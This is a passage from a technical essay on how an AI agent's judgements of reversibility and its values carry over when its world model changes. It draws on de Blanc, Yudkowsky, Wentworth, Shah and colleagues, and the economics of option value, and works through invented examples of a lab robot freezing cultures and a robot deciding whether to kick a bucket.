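De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a computer search ten times for a translation between the two models and reported the best one.

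| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

The mapping gets every utility right, but it translates the agent's movements less well. De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the published figures give the middle square only a 0.276 chance of coming back as itself. If the agent starts on the middle square, steps right and then steps left, the new model predicts with certainty that it will be back where it started. If the agent predicts the same two steps through the old model, it gets a 0.276 chance of being on the middle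 square and about 0.36 for each of the squares beside it. The old model has no middle square, so the translation moves most of the probability to the neighbouring squares and makes a perfectly reversible step look as if it probably can't be undone.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. Colthurst (2013) added two objections. The smaller one is that a robot shouldn't need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new model usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, limited the range of possible speeds and explained how to combine them. The larger one is that *U*(φ(*x*)) gives every new state a number, but probably not the one the robot really wants.

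### A state that splits in two

An invented case shows how a new model can affect reversibility, which neither de Blanc nor Colthurst discusses. A laboratory robot is deciding whether to freeze a cell culture. Its model has two states, growing and frozen. Thawing turns a frozen culture into a growing one and does nothing to one already growing. The restoration standard is a growing culture. Under this model, freezing is certain to be reversible, so the robot, unsure whether anyone needs the culture this week, freezes it.

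The robot then learns that ice can rupture cells. Its new model splits "frozen" into "intact", with a probability of 0.6, and "ruptured", with a probability of 0.4. An intact culture grows again when thawed, but nothing revives a ruptured one. The chance that the robot can undo the freezing is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Freezing has gone from strongly reversible to not even weakly reversible under Med and colleagues' definitions, because one of its outcomes leaves no chance of a return. The robot could find out which outcome it got by looking through a microscope, but this wouldn't help it the way reading the code helps someone at the locked door, because no action can restore a ruptured culture.

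If the robot has frozen ten cultures, the chance that all of them can be recovered also depends on whether they share a cause of damage. If each one ruptures independently, the chance is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If a single freezer setting determined whether they all ruptured or all survived, the chance is still 60 percent.

φ doesn't determine the weights 0.6 and 0.4. It maps new states to old ones, so it can map both "intact" and "ruptured" to "frozen" without implying which is more common. φ⁻¹ maps old states to new ones, but the search sets its values to make the two models match, and they need not reflect how often ice ruptures cells. As *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* (2013) points out, splitting a state introduces new information, so someone has to judge the relative weights of the new distinctions.

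Philosophers discuss the same gap under the name of awareness growth. In an example from *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, someone is 4/5 sure that Jan is on the political left, and then realises that people on the left can be libertarian or authoritarian. The question is how to divide the 4/5. One proposed rule, Reverse Bayesianism, requires the ratios between the old probabilities to stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes it as

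π₁(*E*) / π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*) / π₀(*F*),

where *E* and *F* are events the agent could already describe, and π₀ and π₁ are its probabilities before and after. This would fix how likely the robot thinks a culture is to be frozen rather than growing, but not how likely a frozen one is to be ruptured. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, notes that even this partial rule faces counterexamples. The robot needs evidence about ruptures, perhaps from the same experiments that revealed them.

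### Why utilities carry over and ways back do not

Suppose the robot's old utility function assigned 10 to a growing culture and 5 to a frozen one. If φ maps both "intact" and "ruptured" to "frozen", each gets a utility of 5. Every state in the new model then has a utility, so the robot can plan again. But "intact" and "ruptured" get the same utility even though thawing works only for an intact culture.

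No choice of the mapping φ would correct this. In the old model, thawing leads to a growing culture from every state, so any prediction made through that model is the same for intact and ruptured cultures, even though the real results differ. An agent can translate utilities one state at a time because each utility belongs to a single state. But reversibility depends on how actions connect states, so it carries over reliably only if the mapping preserves those connections, which de Blanc's method does only approximately.

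The robot can still use φ to carry over its restoration standard, counting a state in the new model as restored if φ maps it and the original state to the same state in the old model. It then has to search again for a way back, using the actions and their results in the new model. The figure of 0.6 combines the old standard with the new transition model.

The case also shows how Colthurst's larger objection could prove correct. Perhaps a frozen culture was worth 5 only because someone could thaw it later. The translation then gives the same value to a ruptured culture, which can't be restored. The old utility function included a judgement that the culture's state was reversible, and the translation kept that judgement after it had become false.

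### Actions already taken

With a new model, the robot can correct its estimate but can't undo its decision, because whether the cells ruptured was settled when the culture froze. It can stop freezing other cultures and look for a new remedy, since a discovery that reveals a problem sometimes also provides a way to fix it, as in Jaynes's example of two kinds of argon. If it finds no remedy, it can only note that it took a risk it didn't know about.

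Mistaking a permanent action for a reversible one should hurt a cautious agent more than the opposite mistake. An agent that prefers reversible actions freely takes those it considers reversible and avoids the rest. When its model changes, it may find that some actions it judged reversible were permanent, and it has probably taken many of them already. It may also find that some actions it judged irreversible could have been undone, but it has mostly avoided those and can often still take them. This asymmetry follows from how such an agent chooses, but no experiment has measured it.

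The agent may also keep its mistaken model for a long time. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that act on a wrong causal model and revise it when they observe something it can't explain. In one example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, so people start breeding them. Some escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor learns that the policy was a mistake, but the snakes are still loose. In another, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. It never skips a day, so every sunrise seems to confirm the belief.

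Halpern and colleagues call this second situation a steady state, in which the agent's best action, given its beliefs, never produces evidence against them. Beliefs about how to undo an action seem especially likely to go uncorrected in this way, because an agent usually tests such a belief only when it needs to reverse the action. The laboratory robot could freeze cultures for years without learning that thawing sometimes fails.

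### Keeping values when their objects turn out to have parts

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that values should by default survive a change of ontology. Its example is people who want the world to be warm and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should feel about the motion as they felt about the warmth, and go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and that nothing is left to care about.

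Other cases are harder. If these people had also valued the "heat" of chili peppers, they would discover that their concept covered two different things, and they might have to reconsider which of the two they value. Or they might have adopted the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and decided that they valued this fluid. When the theory fails, they could look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky finds it more appealing to return to the feeling they had about warmth before the theory. He also concedes that consistency can't settle the matter, because someone who stopped caring about warmth would be consistent too.

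This rule would preserve the restoration standard for reversibility. If a room cools and someone reheats it, the warmth has returned, even though the particles are moving along different paths. The rule would not preserve the belief that the room can be reheated, since that is a belief about facts. As with the chili peppers, both new states of the frozen culture inherit the old value by default, but people who revisit their reason for valuing a frozen culture may find that it applies only to the intact one.

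Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, works out more exactly which parts of a utility function have to change. The paper uses graphs with arrows from causes to effects, and splits the total utility into one term for each variable:

*u*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = Σ *u*(*X*ᵢ | Ch(*X*ᵢ)).

Here Ch(*X*ᵢ) stands for the direct effects of *X*ᵢ, and *u*(*x* | *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*) − *u*(*y*) is the value that *x* adds when *y* is given. Suppose a hospital's model of an antibiotic leaves out an adverse reaction that the drug and a patient risk factor cause together. When the doctors add the reaction, they need a new term for it and revised terms for its direct causes. The term for the patient's length of stay can remain unchanged.

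Changes to reversibility can spread further through a model than changes to utilities. If undoing an action takes five steps and the new model rules out the last step, the agent can no longer undo the action, even if every utility term near the beginning is unchanged. An agent that rechecked only the parts of its model where Vassend's method revises utilities could miss some losses of reversibility. The method also assumes a single known graph, but an agent during an ontological crisis may be unsure which graph is right.

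### Values about things that may not exist

Yudkowsky's rule works best when the new model contains something that corresponds to the old object. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers cases where it doesn't. People mostly care about latent variables, things they infer rather than observe, such as trees or other people's happiness. They want other people to *be* happy, not just look happy. But some latent variables may correspond to nothing real. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI trying to help this person can use the person's model, which may predict the world badly, or its own, in which the goal may have no meaning.

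In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Wentworth applied this to penalties that preserve people's ability to get what they want. An AI could preserve the person's ability to make ghosts happy, but it is unclear what that means if ghosts don't exist. Or it could preserve the person's ability to *believe* that the ghosts are happy, but this rewards deception.

The same difficulty should affect judgements of reversibility. Suppose a robot knocks down a house that its owner believes is haunted, and then rebuilds it exactly. The robot has undone the demolition according to its own model, but in the owner's model the ghosts have left for good. Further facts about the house would not settle whether the robot has restored it, because the two models have different standards for restoration and the owner's standard refers to ghosts, which don't exist. If the owner later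 stops believing in ghosts, the earlier judgement that the loss was permanent may turn out to be neither true nor false.

### Concepts rebuilt to serve needs

Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, offers a way to decide which standard should survive. He regards concepts as tools that people develop to meet their needs, so when a concept breaks down, people can rebuild it by asking what it was for. His example is American land law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land. This caused no trouble until aircraft arrived, when it would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala thinks people resolved the question by considering what they already valued, since flights at a sufficient height did landowners no harm.

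On this view, whether someone has undone an action would depend on the need the concept serves. Suppose a farmer sold a field before the law changed and bought it back afterwards. The farmer no longer controls the air above it, so by the old definition of ownership the sale has not been fully undone. If the farmer only wanted the field for grazing cows, nothing that mattered has been lost. But a buyer who had hoped to charge airlines for flying overhead would have lost something that mattered to them.

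One commenter objected that people can't rebuild concepts to serve their values if the crisis has left those values undefined. Sotala replied that the deepest needs, such as feeling safe or loved, usually survive a change of ontology. But he acknowledged that people often come to value for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. A widow may keep her husband's bath water because it comforts her, but she may not accept another source of comfort in its place.

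If Sotala is right, an AI can't learn the standard people will use to judge restoration in the future just by studying the concepts they have now. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* makes the related claim that how people extend concepts to new situations depends on their values. An AI that knew exactly what "owning land" meant in 1900 would still not have known whether the farmer's purchase should include the sky.

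### Features that different models share

Some features of the world may be so easy to recognise that any good model will contain them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical condition for this. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is *natural* if it meets two requirements:

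- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the latent variable, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy.** The agent can work out the latent variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. Measuring any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one portion give almost no further information about those of a distant one.

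Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first agent's latent variable is natural, the second agent can always calculate it from its own latent variable, provided that the second agent's variable also satisfies mediation. This is because the second agent's variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, including any redundant feature. Only natural latent variables carry this guarantee, because the second agent might use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its latent variable, and the first agent's variable has to be calculable from either. When the conditions hold approximately, the results do too.

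Wentworth and Lorell give the example of random processes in which part of the state almost certainly stays the same over a long period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The part that stays the same should be an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end. They don't discuss undoing actions, but their example suggests that a restoration standard should track changes to the lasting part. Those changes remain until someone reverses them, whereas a change to the mixed part, like a disturbance to the air currents in a room, soon stops making any difference. Agents with different ontologies could then agree on which changes to track.

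Such a standard would still miss some things that people value. There may be no other evidence in the world of whose bath a bucket of water came from, so that fact may fail the redundancy requirement. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), a report on this line of research, argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work and may not be natural for an AI. The theory is also at an early stage, and *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises it for having too few worked examples and too much hand-waving in connecting them to the mathematics.

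The guarantee is weakest when an agent replaces a model because it made wrong predictions. It applies only to observations that both models predict equally well, but the laboratory robot's two models disagree about what happens when a frozen culture thaws. Even a shared variable would not be enough, because, as *The Plan − 2025 Update* acknowledges, natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law but reveal little about how those variables are related. A robot and a biologist could therefore agree on what "ruptured" means, and the robot would still have to find out separately whether a ruptured culture can recover.

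## Choosing a state space when the right one is unknown

The laboratory robot had already frozen some cultures when it learned that freezing can kill them. An agent that expects such surprises still has to act before they come. If it can list several state spaces that might contain the distinctions people care about, but doesn't know which one is right, it has to decide which of them to use to judge whether an action is reversible.

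An agent that doesn't know which state space is right could use the finest model it has, or the one that predicts best. It could keep every distinction that any candidate makes, or only the distinctions relevant to value. It could infer what people care about from how they have arranged the world. Or it could use all the candidates at once, weighting each by how likely it is to be right and how much is at stake if it is.

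### The finest model and the most predictive one

The argument for the finest model rests on the proof from the marble example that any course of action that restores a state by a fine standard also restores it by every coarser one. If an agent can undo an action in its finest model, it doesn't need to know which coarser description people's values are about. Fine detail also helps the agent find ways to return to an earlier state, as the code did at the locked door.

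The agent will almost never find an action that passes this test. Armstrong based this objection on molecules, but the passage of time is enough to support it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those hours for good. If a state space includes the date, no action in it is reversible, including doing nothing.

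The finest available model can also be too coarse, so an agent that always uses it may miss a detail that matters while worrying about many that don't. In Jaynes's story, chemists before the discovery of Whifnium used the finest model they had and still judged the mixing of A1 and A2 reversible.

The agent can avoid the first of these problems by using the fine model only to search for ways back and a coarser restoration standard to decide whether it has succeeded, but it then has to choose that standard.

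An agent can choose a state space by how well it predicts what the agent observes. It can test those predictions without asking anyone what they want, and the details that improve them are often the ones it needs to control the result. But this way of choosing isn't neutral, because Shalizi and Moore showed that someone has to decide what to predict before any model can count as the best predictor. Predictability is also a poor sign of value. The position of a clock's hands is among the most predictable things in a room but may matter little, and knowing whose bath filled a bucket may matter to someone even though it helps to predict almost nothing.

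### Keeping every distinction

The common refinement of several candidate models is the coarsest state space that keeps every distinction made by any of them. If one candidate tracks only an object's colour and another only its shape, their common refinement tracks both. If an agent can undo an action under the common refinement, it can also undo that action under whichever candidate is right, so it doesn't have to estimate which one that is.

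This follows from the same proof as before, because the common refinement is at least as fine as every candidate. The converse fails because reversibility under the common refinement requires a single course of action that works for all the candidates, while reversibility under each candidate can require a different one. In the smoky room, for example, the occupant could restore the warmth or the fresh air but not both. Whether this difference matters to an agent that is unsure of its values depends on when it learns what they are.

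Suppose a robot knocks a painted clay bird into a sink. The paint runs and the beak breaks off. The robot has one packet of powder, which makes either enough paint to restore the colour or enough filler to restore the shape. The accident is reversible in a state space that covers only colour and in one that covers only shape, but it is irreversible in their common refinement, which covers both.

The robot knows that the owner cares about only one of the two and thinks each is equally likely. If it asks before opening the packet, it is certain to restore the one that matters. If it has to choose without asking, it succeeds with probability 1/2. More generally, if it gives colour a probability *q*, its best guess succeeds with probability max(*q*, 1 − *q*). Reversibility under each candidate is therefore enough only if the agent learns which candidate is right before it chooses how to reverse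 its action. The powder must also still be usable when the answer comes, and the owner must not turn out to want both.

In this example, the repair closes off possibilities as much as the accident does. A robot in a hurry to make amends might mix the paint and only then learn that the owner is blind and knows the bird by touch.

The weakness of the common refinement is that a single candidate can make an action irreversible. If one candidate tracks individual molecules, the common refinement does too, and almost nothing is reversible. Adding a candidate can make fewer actions reversible but never more, so an agent limited to reversible actions may have fewer options as it considers more candidates. The state space also grows quickly. Ten candidates that each add one independent yes-or-no feature give 1,024 states, and thirty give more than a billion.

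Some candidate models have no common refinement, at least without further assumptions. Refining several models means sorting one set of underlying states into smaller groups, but an ontology with ghosts and one without them don't describe the same set of states. A robot could pair every state of one with every state of the other. It would then have to decide whether a rebuilt house goes with contented ghosts or departed ones, and it couldn't determine this by observation.

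The common refinement is still useful as a first test. If an agent finds an action reversible under it, the agent can go ahead without estimating how likely each candidate state space is to be right. If the action fails the test, the agent learns little, because most harmless actions fail too.

### Inferring what matters from what people have done

If an agent knew which features people valued, it could include those in its restoration standard and add to its model whatever else it needed to predict and control them. Its judgments of reversibility would then match what people care about, and it would not waste effort on permanent changes that nobody minds, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, Sunstein's example of an irreversible loss that calls for no special precautions. But this rule requires knowledge the agent lacks, which was also Krakovna's objection about representations.

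The agent therefore needs evidence, and its surroundings may provide some. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have already been acting. If people have been using a room and its vases are all unbroken, they probably took care not to break them.

Their method describes each state *s* by a list of features *f*(*s*), such as the number of broken vases, and supposes that a person called Alice gives each feature a weight. Her reward in a state is θ · *f*(*s*), where θ is the list of weights. The robot sees only the state *s*₀ that Alice has left behind. For any θ, it can calculate how likely she was to leave that state:

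P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(*h* | θ),

where the sum runs over every history *h* that ends in *s*₀. The calculation assumes that Alice nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest, but chooses almost at random when the options are about equally good. The robot looks for the θ that makes *s*₀ most likely, and then pursues a weighted combination of Alice's inferred reward and the reward its designers gave it.

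Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small gridworlds. One used only the designers' reward, one added a penalty for any change in the features, and one used relative reachability.

| Task | Designers' reward only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
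| Do so without breaking a moving toy train either | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no reward for doing so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train supplied with batteries, with a reward for it | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied, with no reward for it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
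| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

A penalty that covers the wrong features can lead a robot to cause damage. The toy train's position was one of the features, so the robot penalized for every change immediately broke the train to keep it where it was. A penalty that treats all irreversible changes alike can also discourage changes that people want. Nobody replaces a used battery, so relative reachability discourages the robot from using one, even though Alice wants the train to run. The inference method correctly inferred her preference from the fact that one battery was gone and the train was still running. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because that explanation fits the evidence almost equally well.

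The last row shows the method's main weakness. An intact vase is evidence of care only if a careless person might have broken it. Suppose a vase stands in its owner's path, and on each trip she has a 10 percent chance of breaking it if she doesn't care about it and no chance if she does. If she doesn't care, the probability that the vase is still whole after 30 trips is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. A robot that started out undecided and finds the vase whole should be about 96 percent sure that she cares. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would be whole either way, and the robot should remain undecided. Shah and colleagues' robot gave the distant vase a weight close to zero and walked through it.

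The robot spared the vase when it had no information about where Alice had started. It then had to consider several routes she might have taken, some of which went past the vase, so the unbroken vase became evidence that she wanted it intact. The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes a longer period, the unbroken vase is stronger evidence, but finding only two apples in a basket suggests that she hardly wanted apples.

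These experiments can't show which state space to use, because Shah and colleagues wrote the list of features themselves, and their method assigns weights to those features but can't add new ones. They also gave the robot a complete model of how the world changes, which it needs to distinguish what people caused from what would have happened anyway.

Shah and colleagues also point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen but did nothing to put it there, so the robot would infer no preference for it. They expect this problem to matter little for household robots and more for very capable systems. The robot would also miss preferences for anything else that people value but have never had to work for, such as a quiet night or a view of the hills.

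### Weighing the candidates

The last rule keeps all the candidate state spaces. The agent gives each one a credence, the probability that it is right, and estimates the loss from each action if that state space were right. It then takes the action with the best average result, weighted by credence. Losses that are harder to undo count as larger, so reversibility is no longer a separate test.

Take the robot at the pool, with some invented numbers. Kicking the bucket saves time worth 1. The loss is 0.1 if people care only about the quantity of water, because refilling the bucket is a small nuisance. It is 5 if they care about the balance of salts and 100 if they care about the exact molecules. With credences of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, kicking is worth

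1 − (0.90 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 100) = −0.54.

Walking round the bucket is worth 0. The robot can also stop and ask, which costs 0.2 in lost time. Suppose it always gets the right answer and can still kick the bucket afterwards. It will do so only if quantity is all that matters, for a gain of 0.9, so asking is worth

0.90 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.61.

If the robot is more confident that only quantity matters, kicking becomes better than walking round, but asking is still best.

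| Action | Credences 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | Credences 0.95, 0.049, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Kick the bucket | −0.54 | 0.56 |
| Walk round it | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.61 | 0.655 |

The common refinement would classify the kick as irreversible in both columns, while a robot that trusted its most likely candidate would kick the bucket in both. Weighting the candidates gives a more sensible answer than either, and it takes into account the loss from stopping to ask. With the second set of credences, the robot should kick the bucket without asking if the loss from the delay would exceed 0.295.

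### Small credences and large losses

In the first column, the robot gives the candidate about molecules a credence of 1 percent, but that candidate accounts for 1.00 of the 1.54 in expected losses. If the robot dropped it and shared its credence between the other two in proportion to their own credences, kicking the bucket would be worth 0.45. Whether kicking is better than walking round therefore depends on whether the robot includes this unlikely candidate.

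Any candidate can cancel a gain by itself if its loss is large enough. One with a loss of *L* cancels a gain of 1 once its credence reaches 1/*L*, so a loss of a million needs a credence of only one in a million. Nothing limits how large a loss an ontology can assign, and the loss can be arbitrary, as in Armstrong's utility function that heavily penalizes a yellow light. For almost any action, a robot that considers enough candidates will find one that forbids it. Its designers could tell it to ignore candidates below some credence, but a threshold of 2 percent would have excluded the widow.

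Using the figure of 100 also assumes that losses under different ontologies share a scale. If the robot's designers had chosen 40 instead, kicking the bucket would be worth 0.06 under the first set of credences, slightly better than walking round. None of the three ontologies specifies how bad spoiled salt solution is compared with lost bath water, so someone has to decide.

Asking makes the robot less dependent on the size of the loss. If the answer is reliable, the robot never kicks the bucket when the molecules matter, so asking is worth 0.61 whether the loss would have been 40, 100 or a million. Under the second set of credences, asking beats kicking as long as the loss exceeds 5. The robot can therefore know that it should ask without knowing precisely how bad a mistake would be.

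This advantage disappears if the answer doesn't cover the rare case. Suppose the robot asks a pool attendant who knows about the factory's salts but not about the husband. The robot will then kick the bucket if the molecules matter as well as if only quantity does, and asking is worth

0.90 × 0.9 + 0.01 × (1 − 100) − 0.2 = −0.38,

which is worse than walking round without asking anyone.

An ontology missing from the list gets no weight. None of the three candidates includes the eggs of a rare newt, so every number in the table stays the same even if the bucket also contains some. The credences add up to 1, so the robot acts as if it were certain that nothing outside the three candidates could matter.

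The robot's designers could set aside some credence for "something not on the list". If they took 1 percent proportionally from the second set of credences and assigned it a loss of 100, the value of kicking the bucket would fall from 0.56 to −0.44. But they would have made up both numbers, since nobody can estimate the loss of a thing they can't describe. The unknown thing might also be on the path around the bucket. The reserve changes the robot's choice only if some actions seem more likely than others to harm unlisted things, because an equal risk would lower all the values equally. Emptying a container that somebody filled is plausibly riskier than walking on bare concrete, but the weighting rule doesn't provide that judgement about how the world tends to be.

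### Option value in economics

Economists have worked on a similar decision since the 1970s. In Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as Sunstein retells it, the authorities must decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. Logging is effectively permanent, and nobody yet knows what the forest will be worth if it is preserved.

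Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, build on that work and on Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Their model has two periods. Let *d* be 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land. The benefit now is *B*₁(*d*), and the benefit later is *B*₂(*d*, θ), where θ stands for whatever is still unknown. (It has nothing to do with Alice's weights.) If the owners leave the land wild and learn θ before they choose again, they can expect

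*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}],

where E is the average over the possible values of θ. If they leave it wild but learn nothing, they can expect

*B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}.

Option value is the difference between the two. It is never negative, because owners who pick the better use for each value of θ do at least as well as owners who must pick one use for all values.

For the robot, kicking the bucket corresponds to development, and θ is the correct candidate. If kicking later gains as much as kicking immediately, the option value is 0.81 under the first set of credences and 0.855 − 0.56 = 0.295 under the second. The robot loses 0.2 by asking, which is less than either option value.

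Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, examined how this quantity relates to the ordinary value of information. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a conditional value, the value of the information to someone who has not yet developed the land. It is at least as large as the ordinary value. If developing at once pays so well that the owners should do it anyway, learning θ is worth nothing to them, though it could have been worth something if they had waited. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that waiting has this value only because people learn in the meantime, and that they benefit from the information only because they can still choose what to do.

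Under the second set of credences, the robot should wait, even though kicking the bucket now is worth 0.56 and the option value is only 0.295. Comparing only these two numbers is a mistake, because waiting also keeps the chance to kick later, which is worth 0.56 even if the robot learns nothing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, calls this the simple option value. He proves that acting now is strictly better than waiting only if the value of acting now, compared with never acting, exceeds the sum of the two option values. Here the sum is 0.855, or 0.655 after subtracting the 0.2 lost by asking, which is still more than 0.56.

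Fisher and Hanemann estimate an option value for a tract of mountain land in the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a deliberate search had found a perennial wild relative of corn. Breeders hoped to use it to create corn that grows back every year. In this partly hypothetical example, preservation has a 25 percent chance of paying off at all, with a best case of $6.82 billion. The average later benefit is $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development. Someone who compared only the averages would develop the land for any immediate gain. The option value is $328 million, so development is justified only if its immediate gain is at least that large.

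A chance to learn does not always favour waiting. Fisher and Hanemann prove that it does when the choice is between full development and none, but Hanemann notes that some of his results change when people can develop by degrees. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the conclusion holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. A kick is all or nothing, so Fisher and Hanemann's result fits the robot well enough.

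Option value may also matter less than deciding what to count. The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but made much less difference than ordinary valuation questions, such as whether to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Losses that nothing else can replace

Option value explains why a robot should leave the bucket alone while it is unsure what the water means to people. Once the robot learns that the water is from the husband's last bath, it has nothing left to learn, so the option value is zero. The robot should still walk around the bucket, but the reason is now that kicking it is worth −99.

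Sunstein separates these two reasons. People who call an environmental harm irreversible may mean that it takes away options they would pay to keep while they learn more, or that it destroys something distinctive, for which neither money nor any other good is a real substitute. He thinks the first meaning fits climate change best and the second fits the extinction of species. He also cites the view that people may value a wild river for its origins and history, so an artificial watercourse would not replace it.

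Unlike the industrial water, the bath water resembles the river. But whether something has a substitute also depends on the state space, because every bucketful has a perfect substitute in a model that leaves out the water's history.

Sunstein stresses that a thing without substitutes is not infinitely valuable. People pay to protect an endangered species, but only up to a point, and they take some precautions for their children and not others. This supports assigning a large but finite loss to losing the bath water in the robot's calculation but, as Sunstein accepts, it doesn't help anyone choose the number. The price of a new batch is at least a starting point for the industrial water, but the bath water has no replacement whose price could be used.

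A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), adds a case close to the robot's. A loss can be irreparable because nothing restores what people had, because what can be done is not enough, or perhaps because outsiders can never know whether it is enough. A robot that refills the bucket from the pool may be unable to tell which of these applies.

### When the unknown is the ontology itself

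The economists' model treats θ as a random quantity with known probabilities. It fits the robot's decision because the example supplied three candidates, their credences and their losses. An agent unsure of its ontology usually has none of these. Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating" in the corn example, because people had already found the wild plant. They say researchers would have to study an unexplored area, list what lives there and guess at the probabilities. Even those researchers know they are looking for something useful to the economy. A planner in 1800 could have listed timber, game and farmland as reasons to keep a forest, but not genetic information.

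The model also assumes that logging irreversibly closes off an option that preservation keeps open, whatever θ turns out to be. For the robot, θ also determines reversibility, because the kick is reversible if quantity matters and irreversible if the molecules do. The OECD observes that a regrown forest may look just like the original but differ ecologically, so even in the forest case, whether logging is irreversible depends on whether the state space describes the forest's appearance or its ecology.

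Waiting may also be irreversible. While the robot looks for someone to ask, water evaporates from the bucket and the salts become more concentrated, which does damage if people care about the exact concentration. Sunstein finds the same difficulty in environmental policy. Delaying emissions cuts can lead to permanent warming, but making them commits money to equipment, and that money can't be recovered. He concludes that the choice depends on how likely and how large the losses on each side are. An agent can't compare those losses without a state space in which to describe them.

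Another problem is that an agent may not learn anything by waiting. Traeger assumes that the true value of θ becomes known between the two periods. Fisher and Hanemann assume that what people learn doesn't depend on whether they develop the land, which is reasonable for their case because laboratory research, not forest clearance, reveals a plant's medicinal uses. A robot may have no such independent source of information. If the widow has moved away and told nobody about the water, waiting will not help. The robot might even learn more by acting, for example by spilling a cupful and seeing whether anyone objects. If it never touches the bucket, it might never find out whether the water matters, like the tribe that never skips its ritual.

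There may also be no fact to learn. People who valued caloric have to decide for themselves what to value now that they know it doesn't exist, and research can't settle that for them the way it can settle whether a wild grass resists disease. While an agent waits for their decision, its actions may influence what they decide.

Finally, option value is worth having only if whoever chooses later will choose at least as well. The owners in the economists' examples keep the same goals and gain knowledge. But an agent that goes through an ontological crisis may translate its goals badly and then make worse choices, even if every option is still open. Sunstein notes that people sometimes go to trouble to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did before sailing past the Sirens, and calls the benefit precommitment value. A robot with reason to distrust its next ontology could commit in advance to leaving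 such choices to someone else. In the pool example, the robot would leave the bucket where it is until the widow decides what to do with it.
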